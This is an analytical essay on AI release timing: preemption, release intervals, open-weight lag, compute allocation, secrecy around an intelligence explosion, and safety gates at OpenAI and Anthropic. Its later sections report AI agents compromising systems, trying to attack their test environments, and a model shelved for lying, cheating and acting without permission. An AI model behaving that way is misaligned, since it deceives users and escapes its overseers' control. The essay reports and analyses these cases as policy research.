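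Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied this kind of game for firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. With two firms, the threat of preemption makes leading and following equally profitable, but this result does not always hold with more than two.

Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, added secrecy to the patent race. Each firm in their model works towards a breakthrough that its rivals can't observe. The invention then gains value as the firm develops it, but at a slowing rate. The first firm to patent ends the race, so a firm may patent an unfinished invention for fear that a rival will patent first.

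Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted the model to the American seed-breeding industry of the late 1980s and found that the best development time for society was 43% longer than the time firms chose. In the model, weaker patent rights led firms to patent later and raised welfare by up to 46%. Most of that gain came from a drop in the number of firms the industry could support, from four to two. With the number of firms held constant, the gain was only 5%. These figures are rough because Hopenhayn and Squintani couldn't observe how quickly a new seed gains value and had to choose numbers that fitted the rest of the data.

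They also identified reasons for firms to wait too long. For example, a firm that may drop out of the next race gains less from publishing an invention that others will build on, so it keeps improving the invention for longer. Which effect is stronger depends on the number of competitors and how often firms leave. AI developers have less to gain from being first than these seed breeders, because releasing a model doesn't give the developer the right to keep similar models off the market.

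*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies preemption to AI in a preliminary theoretical model. Two firms start at the same time, and each releases one AI system, whose quality rises quickly at first and then levels off. In the main worked example, the first to release gets 70% of the market. A single developer with no rival would release at time 2.40, when quality has reached 91% of its maximum. The best time for society, counting the harm from releasing unfinished systems, is 2.64, when quality has reached 93%. When the two firms compete, the release comes at 0.38, when quality is only 32%. In this example, release is early almost entirely because of rivalry, and very little because firms ignore the harm to others.

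Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.38, but the model's own payoffs don't support this. If both did, each would have half the market with a poor product. Either could earn 40% more by waiting until 2.40 and selling a good product to the remaining 30%. One firm should therefore release early and the other much later. Even in this very competitive market, progress would not look smooth, because the public would get a weak AI model and then one almost three times as good.

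Qi also finds that each extra competitor brings the release forward, but by less than the one before. With the same numbers, adding a third firm moves the release from 0.38 to about 0.17. This finding extends the two-firm reasoning to larger groups, and Fudenberg and Tirole's result suggests treating that extension with caution.

Two of Qi's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that each firm releases only once and can't improve its model afterwards, which makes an early release much worse for the firm than it would be if the firm could update its product every few weeks. The second is that harm falls as quality rises. That is reasonable for a chatbot that makes mistakes, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was too good at hacking.

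### Intel without AMD

Preemption affects when firms release the capabilities they have. Competition also affects how much they invest in better ones, but it doesn't always increase that investment.

Goettler and Gordon built their model of the chip industry from data for 1993 to 2004, when Intel and AMD sold 95% of the processors in personal computers. They estimated how customers choose chips and how well each firm turns research spending into better ones, then removed AMD from the model. Intel's chips would have improved 4.2% faster because Intel could have charged about 50% more, making upgrade sales more profitable. Customers would still have been worse off by $12 billion a year.

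This result depends on buyers already owning computers, as most did in 2004, when 82% of purchases were replacements. If first-time buyers had arrived fast enough, an Intel without AMD would have innovated more slowly than one competing with it. The effect of competition also reversed when Goettler and Gordon ignored the durability of chips. People who rent an AI model don't own an old copy they can keep using, so the study is evidence that competition can slow innovation, but weaker evidence that it does so in AI.

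Intel's progress was uneven even though it had a rival. The two firms' best chips improved by 10% to 11% a quarter on average, but they improved by more than 20% in nearly a fifth of quarters and not at all in more than a fifth. The largest gains came when a firm redesigned its chip.

### How often each company releases

Epoch AI publishes a release date and a capability score for each model in its index. The table below uses this data, through May 2026, to count releases in each company's main line of top models. It leaves out smaller models and OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions.

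| Company | Models counted | Days between releases | Average interval | Average gain per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4, 5.5 | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49 | 52 days | 1.6 points |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 75, 111, 73, 70 | 82 days | 3.2 points |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025), 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 154, 93 | 124 days | 5.0 points |

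The companies that released more often took smaller steps. Over the periods counted, all three improved by 12 to 15 points a year, so most of the difference in step size comes from how often they released. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the measured size of any single step is unreliable. GPT-5.1, for example, scored slightly lower than GPT-5.

Segreto counts more kinds of model and finds that the intervals between releases shortened faster. Anthropic's average interval fell from 116 days in 2024 to 55 in 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI's fell from 103 to 52 and then 35. Google's lengthened in 2026. Segreto attributes part of the shortening to companies releasing intermediate versions instead of saving everything for an annual flagship, a change they can make only once. The count is also incomplete. Segreto writes that Meta had released no frontier language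 model since April 2025, but Epoch's data include Meta's Muse Spark from April 2026.

Later releases don't suggest that intervals are still shrinking quickly. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) dates OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 to 9 July, 77 days after GPT-5.5. The dates in Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put 84 days between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

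Companies also seem to watch each other's release dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all released major models within 25 days in November and December 2025. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models within minutes of each other. If both had released on random weekdays at the rates in the table, their chance of sharing at least one release date in a year would have been roughly one in ten, and a match to within minutes would have been far less likely. Clustered launches like these undo some of the smoothing that competition brings when rivals release at different times.

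Qi reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "Code Red" in late 2025 after Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and moved staff and resources to the next release. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Pretraining alone usually takes weeks or months, so OpenAI probably already had most of the model ready. In that case, Google's launch shortened the release lag but had little effect on what OpenAI could build.

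### Whether customers switch

A rival's launch matters most if customers respond to it, but there is little public evidence on how many do. Segreto claims that a developer that slows down loses its business customers "within a quarter", but gives no sales data. Qi assumes the first firm's 70% share rather than estimating it. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated an AI market with 51 groups of customers, who differed in how hard they found it to switch and how much they trusted leaderboards. They had to set these values by hand, which they list as a limitation.

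If customers can easily switch models, a developer that falls behind loses sales at once and has to respond quickly. But it can also win those customers back with its next release, so it loses little by letting a rival go first. The pressure to be first is stronger when new customers choose freely and then find it hard to leave, for example because a company has built its software around one model. Qi therefore predicts earlier releases in the market for business software than in consumer chatbots, though nobody has yet tested this properly.

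If users can easily switch between models, a developer might reasonably keep an improved model in reserve and release it when a rival launches. OpenAI's quick response to Gemini 3 is consistent with this, but OpenAI may also have been working as fast as it could.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models put a different kind of pressure on the leading developers, because anyone can download them for free. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

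This method favors open models because it counts one as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of Epoch's uncertainty simulations. If the open model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's, the lag rises to six months. Epoch adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder on the public ones. Epoch also has no scores for many unreleased closed models, so the lag behind the best internal models is longer.

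Raschka used a different index and found that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had grown from 64 days at its release in November because its score stayed the same as time passed. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Raschka's 93-day figure doesn't show that open models have gained a month since Epoch's study, because it measures the lag on a single day, while Epoch's figure is an average over five months.

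The lag also depends on the skill. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for cybersecurity.

If open models lag closed ones by four months, a closed model that only just leads the public frontier has about four months before people can download something similar. If its developer holds it for two months without improving it, half that time is gone. In the waiting rule, this acts like a very high interest rate. But the model doesn't become worthless when a free one catches up. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, observes that many people keep paying for the most capable model because it can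 do valuable tasks that open models can't yet.

A developer whose model is far ahead faces less pressure to release it quickly. If its private model is six months ahead of the public frontier, open models may take about ten months to match it.

### When a developer can afford to wait

A developer with a long lead is unlikely to be overtaken, so it can keep improving its model until the monthly gain falls to the interest rate. In one part of Qi's paper, the faster of two firms releases early because the slower one can't beat it, but a later prediction is that a firm with a large lead should wait. The later prediction makes more sense, since a leader only has to release just before its rival would be ready to.

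Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that even a tiny head start can sometimes drive rivals out of a race if they can't leapfrog the leader. AI developers have overtaken each other many times since GPT-4, so a small lead offers little protection. A developer also can't be sure how long its lead is, because it can't see its rivals' internal models.

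Rivals might also hold back without agreeing to. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms adopting late is an equilibrium, meaning neither can do better by moving first. Suppose each of two developers would earn $30 million more by waiting for a better model. If one releases early, it takes an extra $20 million a month in sales until the other responds, and both lose the benefit of waiting. Releasing early pays only if the response takes more than six weeks. Developers that respond quickly to each other can therefore find it easier to hold back than those that respond slowly.

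Tacit restraint is much harder with many developers because all of them have to wait, including those that offer open-weight models. A company several months behind may gain a lot from launching while the leaders hold back. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals continued. Clear evidence of tacit restraint would be hard to find because outsiders can't distinguish it from several companies being unready at once.

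It is more plausible that developers share a reason to delay. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to study when a developer should give a new model to cyber defenders before everyone else, and applies the analysis to Mythos Preview. A public release gives attackers and defenders the model at the same time. Attackers can turn a flaw into a working attack faster than defenders can ship a fix, so defenders benefit from a head start. Any rival with an equally capable model has the same reason to wait, so each developer is less likely to be overtaken while it waits. If that reason then disappears for all of them at once, the capabilities of publicly available models may jump.

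Open-weight models limit how long such a delay is useful. If they are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, attackers will be able to download much of a withheld ability within about that time of its first appearance in a closed public model, or somewhat later if the leading developers have kept it private. By October 2026, Epoch AI had used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

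## Keeping the best model for internal use

An AI developer can benefit from a model without releasing it by using it internally. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Model 2 heavily although the company had no plans to sell it. This makes an unreleased model more useful than an unused patent, which gives its owner only some protection against rivals.

A developer can sell access to its best model and still use it internally, because it can run many copies at once. Only the chips are scarce, since an hour of chip time that goes to a customer can't also go to research. A chip shortage is therefore a reason to sell less computing, but not necessarily to sell a weaker model. A developer that withholds its best model completely needs some further motive, such as high running costs or the fear that rivals will copy it.

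### What an hour of chip time is worth

Suppose an hour of chip time costs the developer c, customers would pay p for the model's work in that hour, and the same hour of research would be worth v to the developer. Selling the hour earns a margin of p − c, and research gains v − c. The chip costs the same either way, so the developer should keep the hour for research if

v > p

To estimate v, the developer has to decide how much faster research is worth in dollars. If 100 million extra chip-hours would bring the next model a month sooner, and that month is worth $600 million, each chip-hour is worth $6. Research is then a better use of the chips than serving customers who pay $3 per chip-hour. The next 100 million chip-hours will probably help less, because the developer runs its most promising experiments first. If they save only half a month, each is worth $3, and the developer has no reason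 to take more chips away from customers.

A better model can raise both v and p, because it speeds up research and customers will pay more for its work. If the model is much better at AI research than at anything customers want, the developer should move chips towards research. If banks and drug companies find it just as useful, the split of chips between research and customers may hardly change. The developer could also use the model to run its own businesses, but its customers probably know of many more profitable uses than it does.

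Developers would have more reason to use their computing for research instead of selling it to customers if AI no longer needed people to help improve it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one such scenario, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to The Decoder, only computing would then limit the pace of progress, so every hour of computing sold to customers would delay the next model. As long as people still have to choose and check the experiments, extra chips help less.

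### Using an expensive model to train cheaper ones

When chips are scarce, a developer may do better to sell a weaker model if it earns more per hour of chip time. Suppose one hour produces either 1 million tokens from a large model, which sell for $20, or 10 million tokens from a small one, which sell for $3 per million. The small model earns $30 an hour instead of $20, even though its price per token is lower. The developer would do better to sell the small model and keep the large one for internal use.

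Distillation gives a developer a reason to use its large model internally. Suppose customers want a billion answers, each costing $1 to produce with the large model and 10 cents with the small one. Serving them all with the large model would cost $1 billion. If the developer instead used the large model to write 10 million examples for training the small one, the examples would cost $10 million and serving customers would cost $100 million. The developer would save $890 million, minus the cost of training the small model.

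This would tend to smooth public progress, because one large advance inside the company could supply several generations of small models, each a little closer to the teacher in capability.

Distillation doesn't explain why a developer would refuse to sell the large model at any price. In the example, the developer could charge $30 per million tokens and earn as much per hour as it does from the small model. A few customers with difficult problems might pay that. The developer would still decline to sell it if there were too few of them to cover the cost of testing and launching another product, or if it feared that a rival would be among the buyers.

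### Denying rivals a model to copy

Rivals can use distillation too. If a developer sells access to its best model, another company can train on the model's answers and acquire some of its skill without repeating the research. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American AI would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distill from, and worse models and algorithms to steal.

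Suppose the best model earns $3 per hour of chip time and a weaker one earns $2. The developer should withhold the best model if selling an hour of its output would help rivals enough to cost the developer more than $1. The output is unlikely to help rivals that much if they already have models nearly as good, but more likely to if the developer is far ahead. The developer with the largest gap between its internal and public models may therefore have the strongest reason to maintain that gap.

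Rivals can also learn from information about how a model works. In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

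Fear of copying hasn't kept Anthropic from selling strong models. Fable 5 is the restricted Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so rivals could buy most of Mythos 5's answers from the day Fable 5 went on sale. Withholding outputs may not gain a developer much time. DeepSeek soon matched OpenAI's olympiad result while OpenAI's model was still private.

### Paying for the chips

Even if research is the most valuable use of every chip, a developer has to pay for the chips. Suppose it has 100 units of computing, which cost 1 each and earn 3 each when sold. It has to sell a third of them to cover the bill, leaving two-thirds for research. If investors cover 40 of the bill, it needs only 60 from customers, so it has to sell a fifth of the units.

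The developer needs sales, but it doesn't have to sell its best model. If it sells a weaker model that earns 2 per unit of computing, it can still pay the bill by using more of its computing to serve customers.

| Model on sale | Earnings per unit sold | Money from investors | Units sold | Units left for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 0 | 33 | 67 |
| Best | 3 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Weaker | 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
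| Weaker | 2 | 40 | 30 | 70 |

Withholding the best model leaves this developer with 17 fewer units of research computing if it has no investors and 10 fewer if it does. It could use the best model for research in all four cases, so it would withhold the model only for another benefit, such as keeping it from rivals.

Competition limits how weak the product can be. If a rival offers something much better and earnings fall below 1 per unit, the developer can't pay for its computing even by selling all of it. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% in three months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considered this disappointing and attributed it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with OpenAI's. If he is right, even a modest disadvantage in quality can reduce a developer's sales.

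Real margins are probably smaller than in the example. PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, at about 44% in the second quarter. If computing were the only cost, each unit sold would bring in about 1.8 times what it cost. To cover its costs, a developer without investors would have to sell 56% of its computing, and one with 40 from investors would have to sell 34%. Salaries and other costs would raise both percentages.

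According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's October securities filing, the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. It had also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, about six times its cash. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) treats the size of these off-balance-sheet commitments as a risk to the company's stability. Anthropic could probably afford to sell much less for a while, but it will need customers or new investors to pay for most of the computing it has promised to buy.

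### How much of Anthropic's research Claude does

The more research an internal model can do, the more its developer gains by giving it chips. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the average for 2024. Both figures come from Anthropic's amended securities filing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a Chinese financial news item.

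These figures measure how much code Claude wrote, not how much time it saved. If an engineer still writes 100 lines a day and Claude adds 900, Claude's share is 90%, but the extra 900 lines might be valuable or nearly worthless. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that AI writing 90% of the code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because people could use it to produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. The time researchers spend on tasks other than coding also limits the gain. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher finishes projects only 1.7 times as fast.

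*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, estimated that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, based on ratings from the company's own models. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that the figure had been zero in February. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it "end-to-end from a high-level prompt" under human supervision. It "collaborates" if it does large parts under close direction, and about 90% of the work met at least this lower standard. Roughly 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the company in August.

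The 26% figure is more relevant than the share of code, but it relies on Claude models judging Claude's own work. It also measures who does the work, not how much faster the company improves its models. METR tried to measure that speed directly. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing employee surveys, data on computing and staffing, and test scores for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

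METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one. But the estimate that the pace doubled is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Progress may also be slower on messier work than on tasks with clear answers.

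Researchers had disagreed in the spring about how much faster staff would have to work to produce a doubling. Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was then seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that this means working at about 40 times the normal speed, and argues that around 5 times would be enough. Redwood Research also doubts that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive. METR's estimate of a doubling a few months later fits Redwood Research's conversion better, unless productivity had risen enormously in the meantime.

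### What developers disclose about their computing

Outsiders can't tell from code shares and research speeds how a developer divides its chips between customers and research. Anthropic's September post named compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track, and gave a snapshot of the company's own figures. Anthropic planned to have independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

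The next month, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing required before it could sell shares to the public, gave investors much more information about its finances. But the ten main points that Mowshowitz took from it didn't include how the company splits its computing between customers and research. In September, 22V Research (2026) roughly calculated Anthropic's revenue by assuming that the company sells half of its computing. That is close to the 56% implied by PitchBook's margin, but Anthropic disclosed neither number.

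Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to get better figures on how AI companies use their computing power. A company would log each job's user, chip type and data, plus the model used if the job runs a finished one. It would then sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In their hypothetical example, 19% of computing power serves customers and 64% goes to research that makes AI more capable. The rest is idle or goes to safeguards, other research and customer requests that the company later uses in training.

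A company could cheat by mislabeling capabilities research or by doing it on unreported computers. Dean and Larsen think a determined cheater could defeat their basic method, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. They also suggest using the logs to verify how long a company waits before deploying a model. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that any rule delaying internal deployment would need checks like these, because a company could otherwise run the model early on unmonitored chips.

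### Whether a company could hide an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems doing AI research make their successors better extremely quickly. A company in one might want to hide it, because rivals could race harder, a foreign government could try to steal the model, and the company's own government could shut the project down or take it over. That government might also demand secrecy for military reasons.

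Secrecy would be easier if AI did most of the work. A human project of this size would involve hundreds of researchers, any of whom could reveal it. A small group might instead direct thousands of AI agents, monitor everything they write and erase their memories afterwards. The company could keep other employees away from the project and use AI to watch for leaks.

A developer that keeps its best model for internal use could pay for an intelligence explosion by selling weaker models, and perhaps by selling limited access to the best one to a few rich customers such as trading firms. Nobody knows what an intelligence explosion would cost, and plausible guesses range from under $100 million to $2 trillion. If it cost $10 billion to $100 billion, Anthropic's cash in October would have been enough, provided the company could put off its other spending.

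However, companies have usually had good reasons to be open about their progress. Investors want to see growth, and a famous product helps attract staff. According to Mowshowitz, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan in Anthropic's filing, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic would therefore want investors to know about an impressive acceleration. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early November that Anthropic considered a drastic acceleration imminent. Hiring and fundraising would matter less to a company that could already rely on AI workers and its own cash.

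Employees also leak, as Mills's sources did in November 2026. But outsiders have heard many exaggerated claims about AI and might dismiss a leak as one more. A whistleblower would probably need proof, such as research the model produced or a log of it working alone.

Large data centers are even harder to hide, because satellites can photograph them and suppliers have their own disclosure obligations. Smalera (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1* that a SpaceX filing, not an Anthropic one, revealed a reported contract for Anthropic to buy $1.25 billion of computing a month from xAI. But a data center running research agents looks much like one serving customers. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how much customers use the models and how many chips that use requires.

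A company might also need customers to show it how its models fail in real work. This is a reason to keep serving the public, but the company could get much of the same data from weaker models while keeping its best one for internal use.

A company that depends on outside money and many employees would find it hard to keep an intelligence explosion completely secret for long, but it could more easily hide how far the explosion had gone. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible.

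METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise a steady pace. The scores of unreleased models made the acceleration much clearer. METR published its findings on 5 November, about three months after the August report. During an intelligence explosion, a delay that long could leave the public several generations of models behind.

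## Safety tests and government approval as reasons for delay

A developer may hold a model back because it failed a safety test, or because a government wants to examine it first. In both cases the model has to pass a release gate, which consists of a test, a threshold, a decision and a consequence. Suppose a developer gives every new model 100 hacking tasks and has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes more than 60. If its latest model completes 75, managers decide whether the developer's safeguards are strong enough, and then launch the model, launch it with some abilities restricted, wait, or cancel it.

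Safety tests or government approval can be required at public release, at internal deployment or during training. A requirement at public release tends to widen the gap between internal and public capabilities, because the developer can keep using the model and building its successor while customers wait. A requirement at internal deployment also keeps the model from the developer's own staff. A requirement during training stops the developer from making the model stronger, which slows both internal and public progress.

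### How OpenAI cleared GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI runs automated tests on each new frontier model and sends the results to an internal Safety Advisory Group. The group can ask for deeper testing before it recommends what to do. OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can reject the recommendation.

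Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before release. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has specified them. For AI self-improvement, the ability most relevant to takeoff, a High model needs only tighter security. One sign of Critical self-improvement is that AI produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months.

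OpenAI first had to apply the Critical rules in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's AI agents had compromised another company's systems during a hacking evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

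On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of disguised hacking requests in one set of tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. Selected organisations got access on 3 September, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

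Less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the launch. In practice, the "Critical" rating set conditions that OpenAI could meet fairly quickly, though the name suggests a prohibition. OpenAI also wrote the conditions and judged whether it had met them.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but called off the release on 28 September. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) says the model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission,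 sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

The test measured alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want, rather than dangerous knowledge. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", which doesn't show how close it came. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. If persistence makes an agent both more useful and more likely to act without authorisation, the strongest models will fail alignment tests most often.

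NPR reported that OpenAI had delayed the model, while Zeff reported that the company had scrapped it and would concentrate on making later, more capable models safer. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. It may have been a repaired version of GPT-6.1 or a separate model, though the difference would matter little to customers. The UK AI Security Institute's December report on the two released Astra models shows that OpenAI rates both as Critical, so GPT-6.2 Astra did not pass by being less capable at hacking.

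The public got GPT-6.2 two to three months after GPT-6 Astra, which was not an unusually long wait, since OpenAI had taken 77 days to go from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. But customers never got the version between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, so the step was probably larger than it would have been with that release.

OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before it shelved GPT-6.1. It had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. September's delays therefore affected the development of capabilities as well as their release.

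OpenAI now has other checks that come before release. For Astra and similar models, it introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, much like the 24-hour review Anthropic held before letting staff use Mythos Preview. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it shelved GPT-6.1, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

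External testing accounts for little of the delay. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which Claude Opus 4.6 compiled and a person spot-checked, lists the access periods that developers have disclosed. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 and three weeks with GPT-5. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, about a week longer than METR had with GPT-5.

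### The US government's measures in 2026

A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the US government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. The framework applies at public release, and it may not cause any delay if the government tests a model while the developer is still preparing it. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 105 days before the public got Fable 5, so a 30-day government test would have fit within that time.

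The order explicitly imposes no licensing requirement, but the government soon used stronger powers. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They were available again on 1 July. AI Futures Notes suggests that the controls may also have delayed internal use of Fable, but not its development.

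OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which describes all three measures, argues that together they amount to licensing in practice. A company that has just seen the government withdraw a rival's product has good reason to agree to such a request. The public doesn't know what the government is testing for, though developers may. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

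### California, New York and the European Union

State and European laws mostly require developers to assess risks and publish information rather than get government approval for each model. AI Futures Notes summarises the main duties. California's SB 53 covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Before publicly deploying a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, they must publish a report on its catastrophic risks, their evaluations and the role of outside evaluators. New York's RAISE Act contains the same requirements and takes effect at the start of 2027. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state quarterly risk summaries and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and how they review their safeguards before using a model extensively inside the company.

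The EU AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which it presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". To sell such a model in the EU, the developer has to evaluate it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. Article 52 also requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen during training. A developer that isn't ready can launch elsewhere first. That would delay access for Europeans without making the best public model in the world any less capable.

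Laws based on computing power are easier to plan for than tests of ability. A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will use before it starts, so it can prepare the paperwork in advance, but it can't be certain whether the model will turn out to be deceptive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the California and EU rules, uses the compute thresholds in those rules, but the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

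### Proposals to act before release

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed an earlier delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A developer with a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause but would let the government block risky training. He would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies.

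The cost of the wait depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose the next model would take 180 days to build with existing tools and the new model doubles the speed of the work. Without a wait, the job takes 90 days. With a 60-day wait, researchers do 60 days' work with the old tools and the remaining 120 days' work in 60, so the job takes 120 days. If w is the wait and s is the speed-up, the delay is

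w × (1 − 1/s)

provided the job would have taken longer than the wait anyway. A doubling in speed turns a 60-day wait into a 30-day delay. A tenfold speed-up turns it into a 54-day delay, and the job takes 72 days instead of 18. The rule therefore has little effect on ordinary progress and a large one during a takeoff. If the developer could sell the model during the wait, customers might even be using it for their own work before the developer's researchers could.

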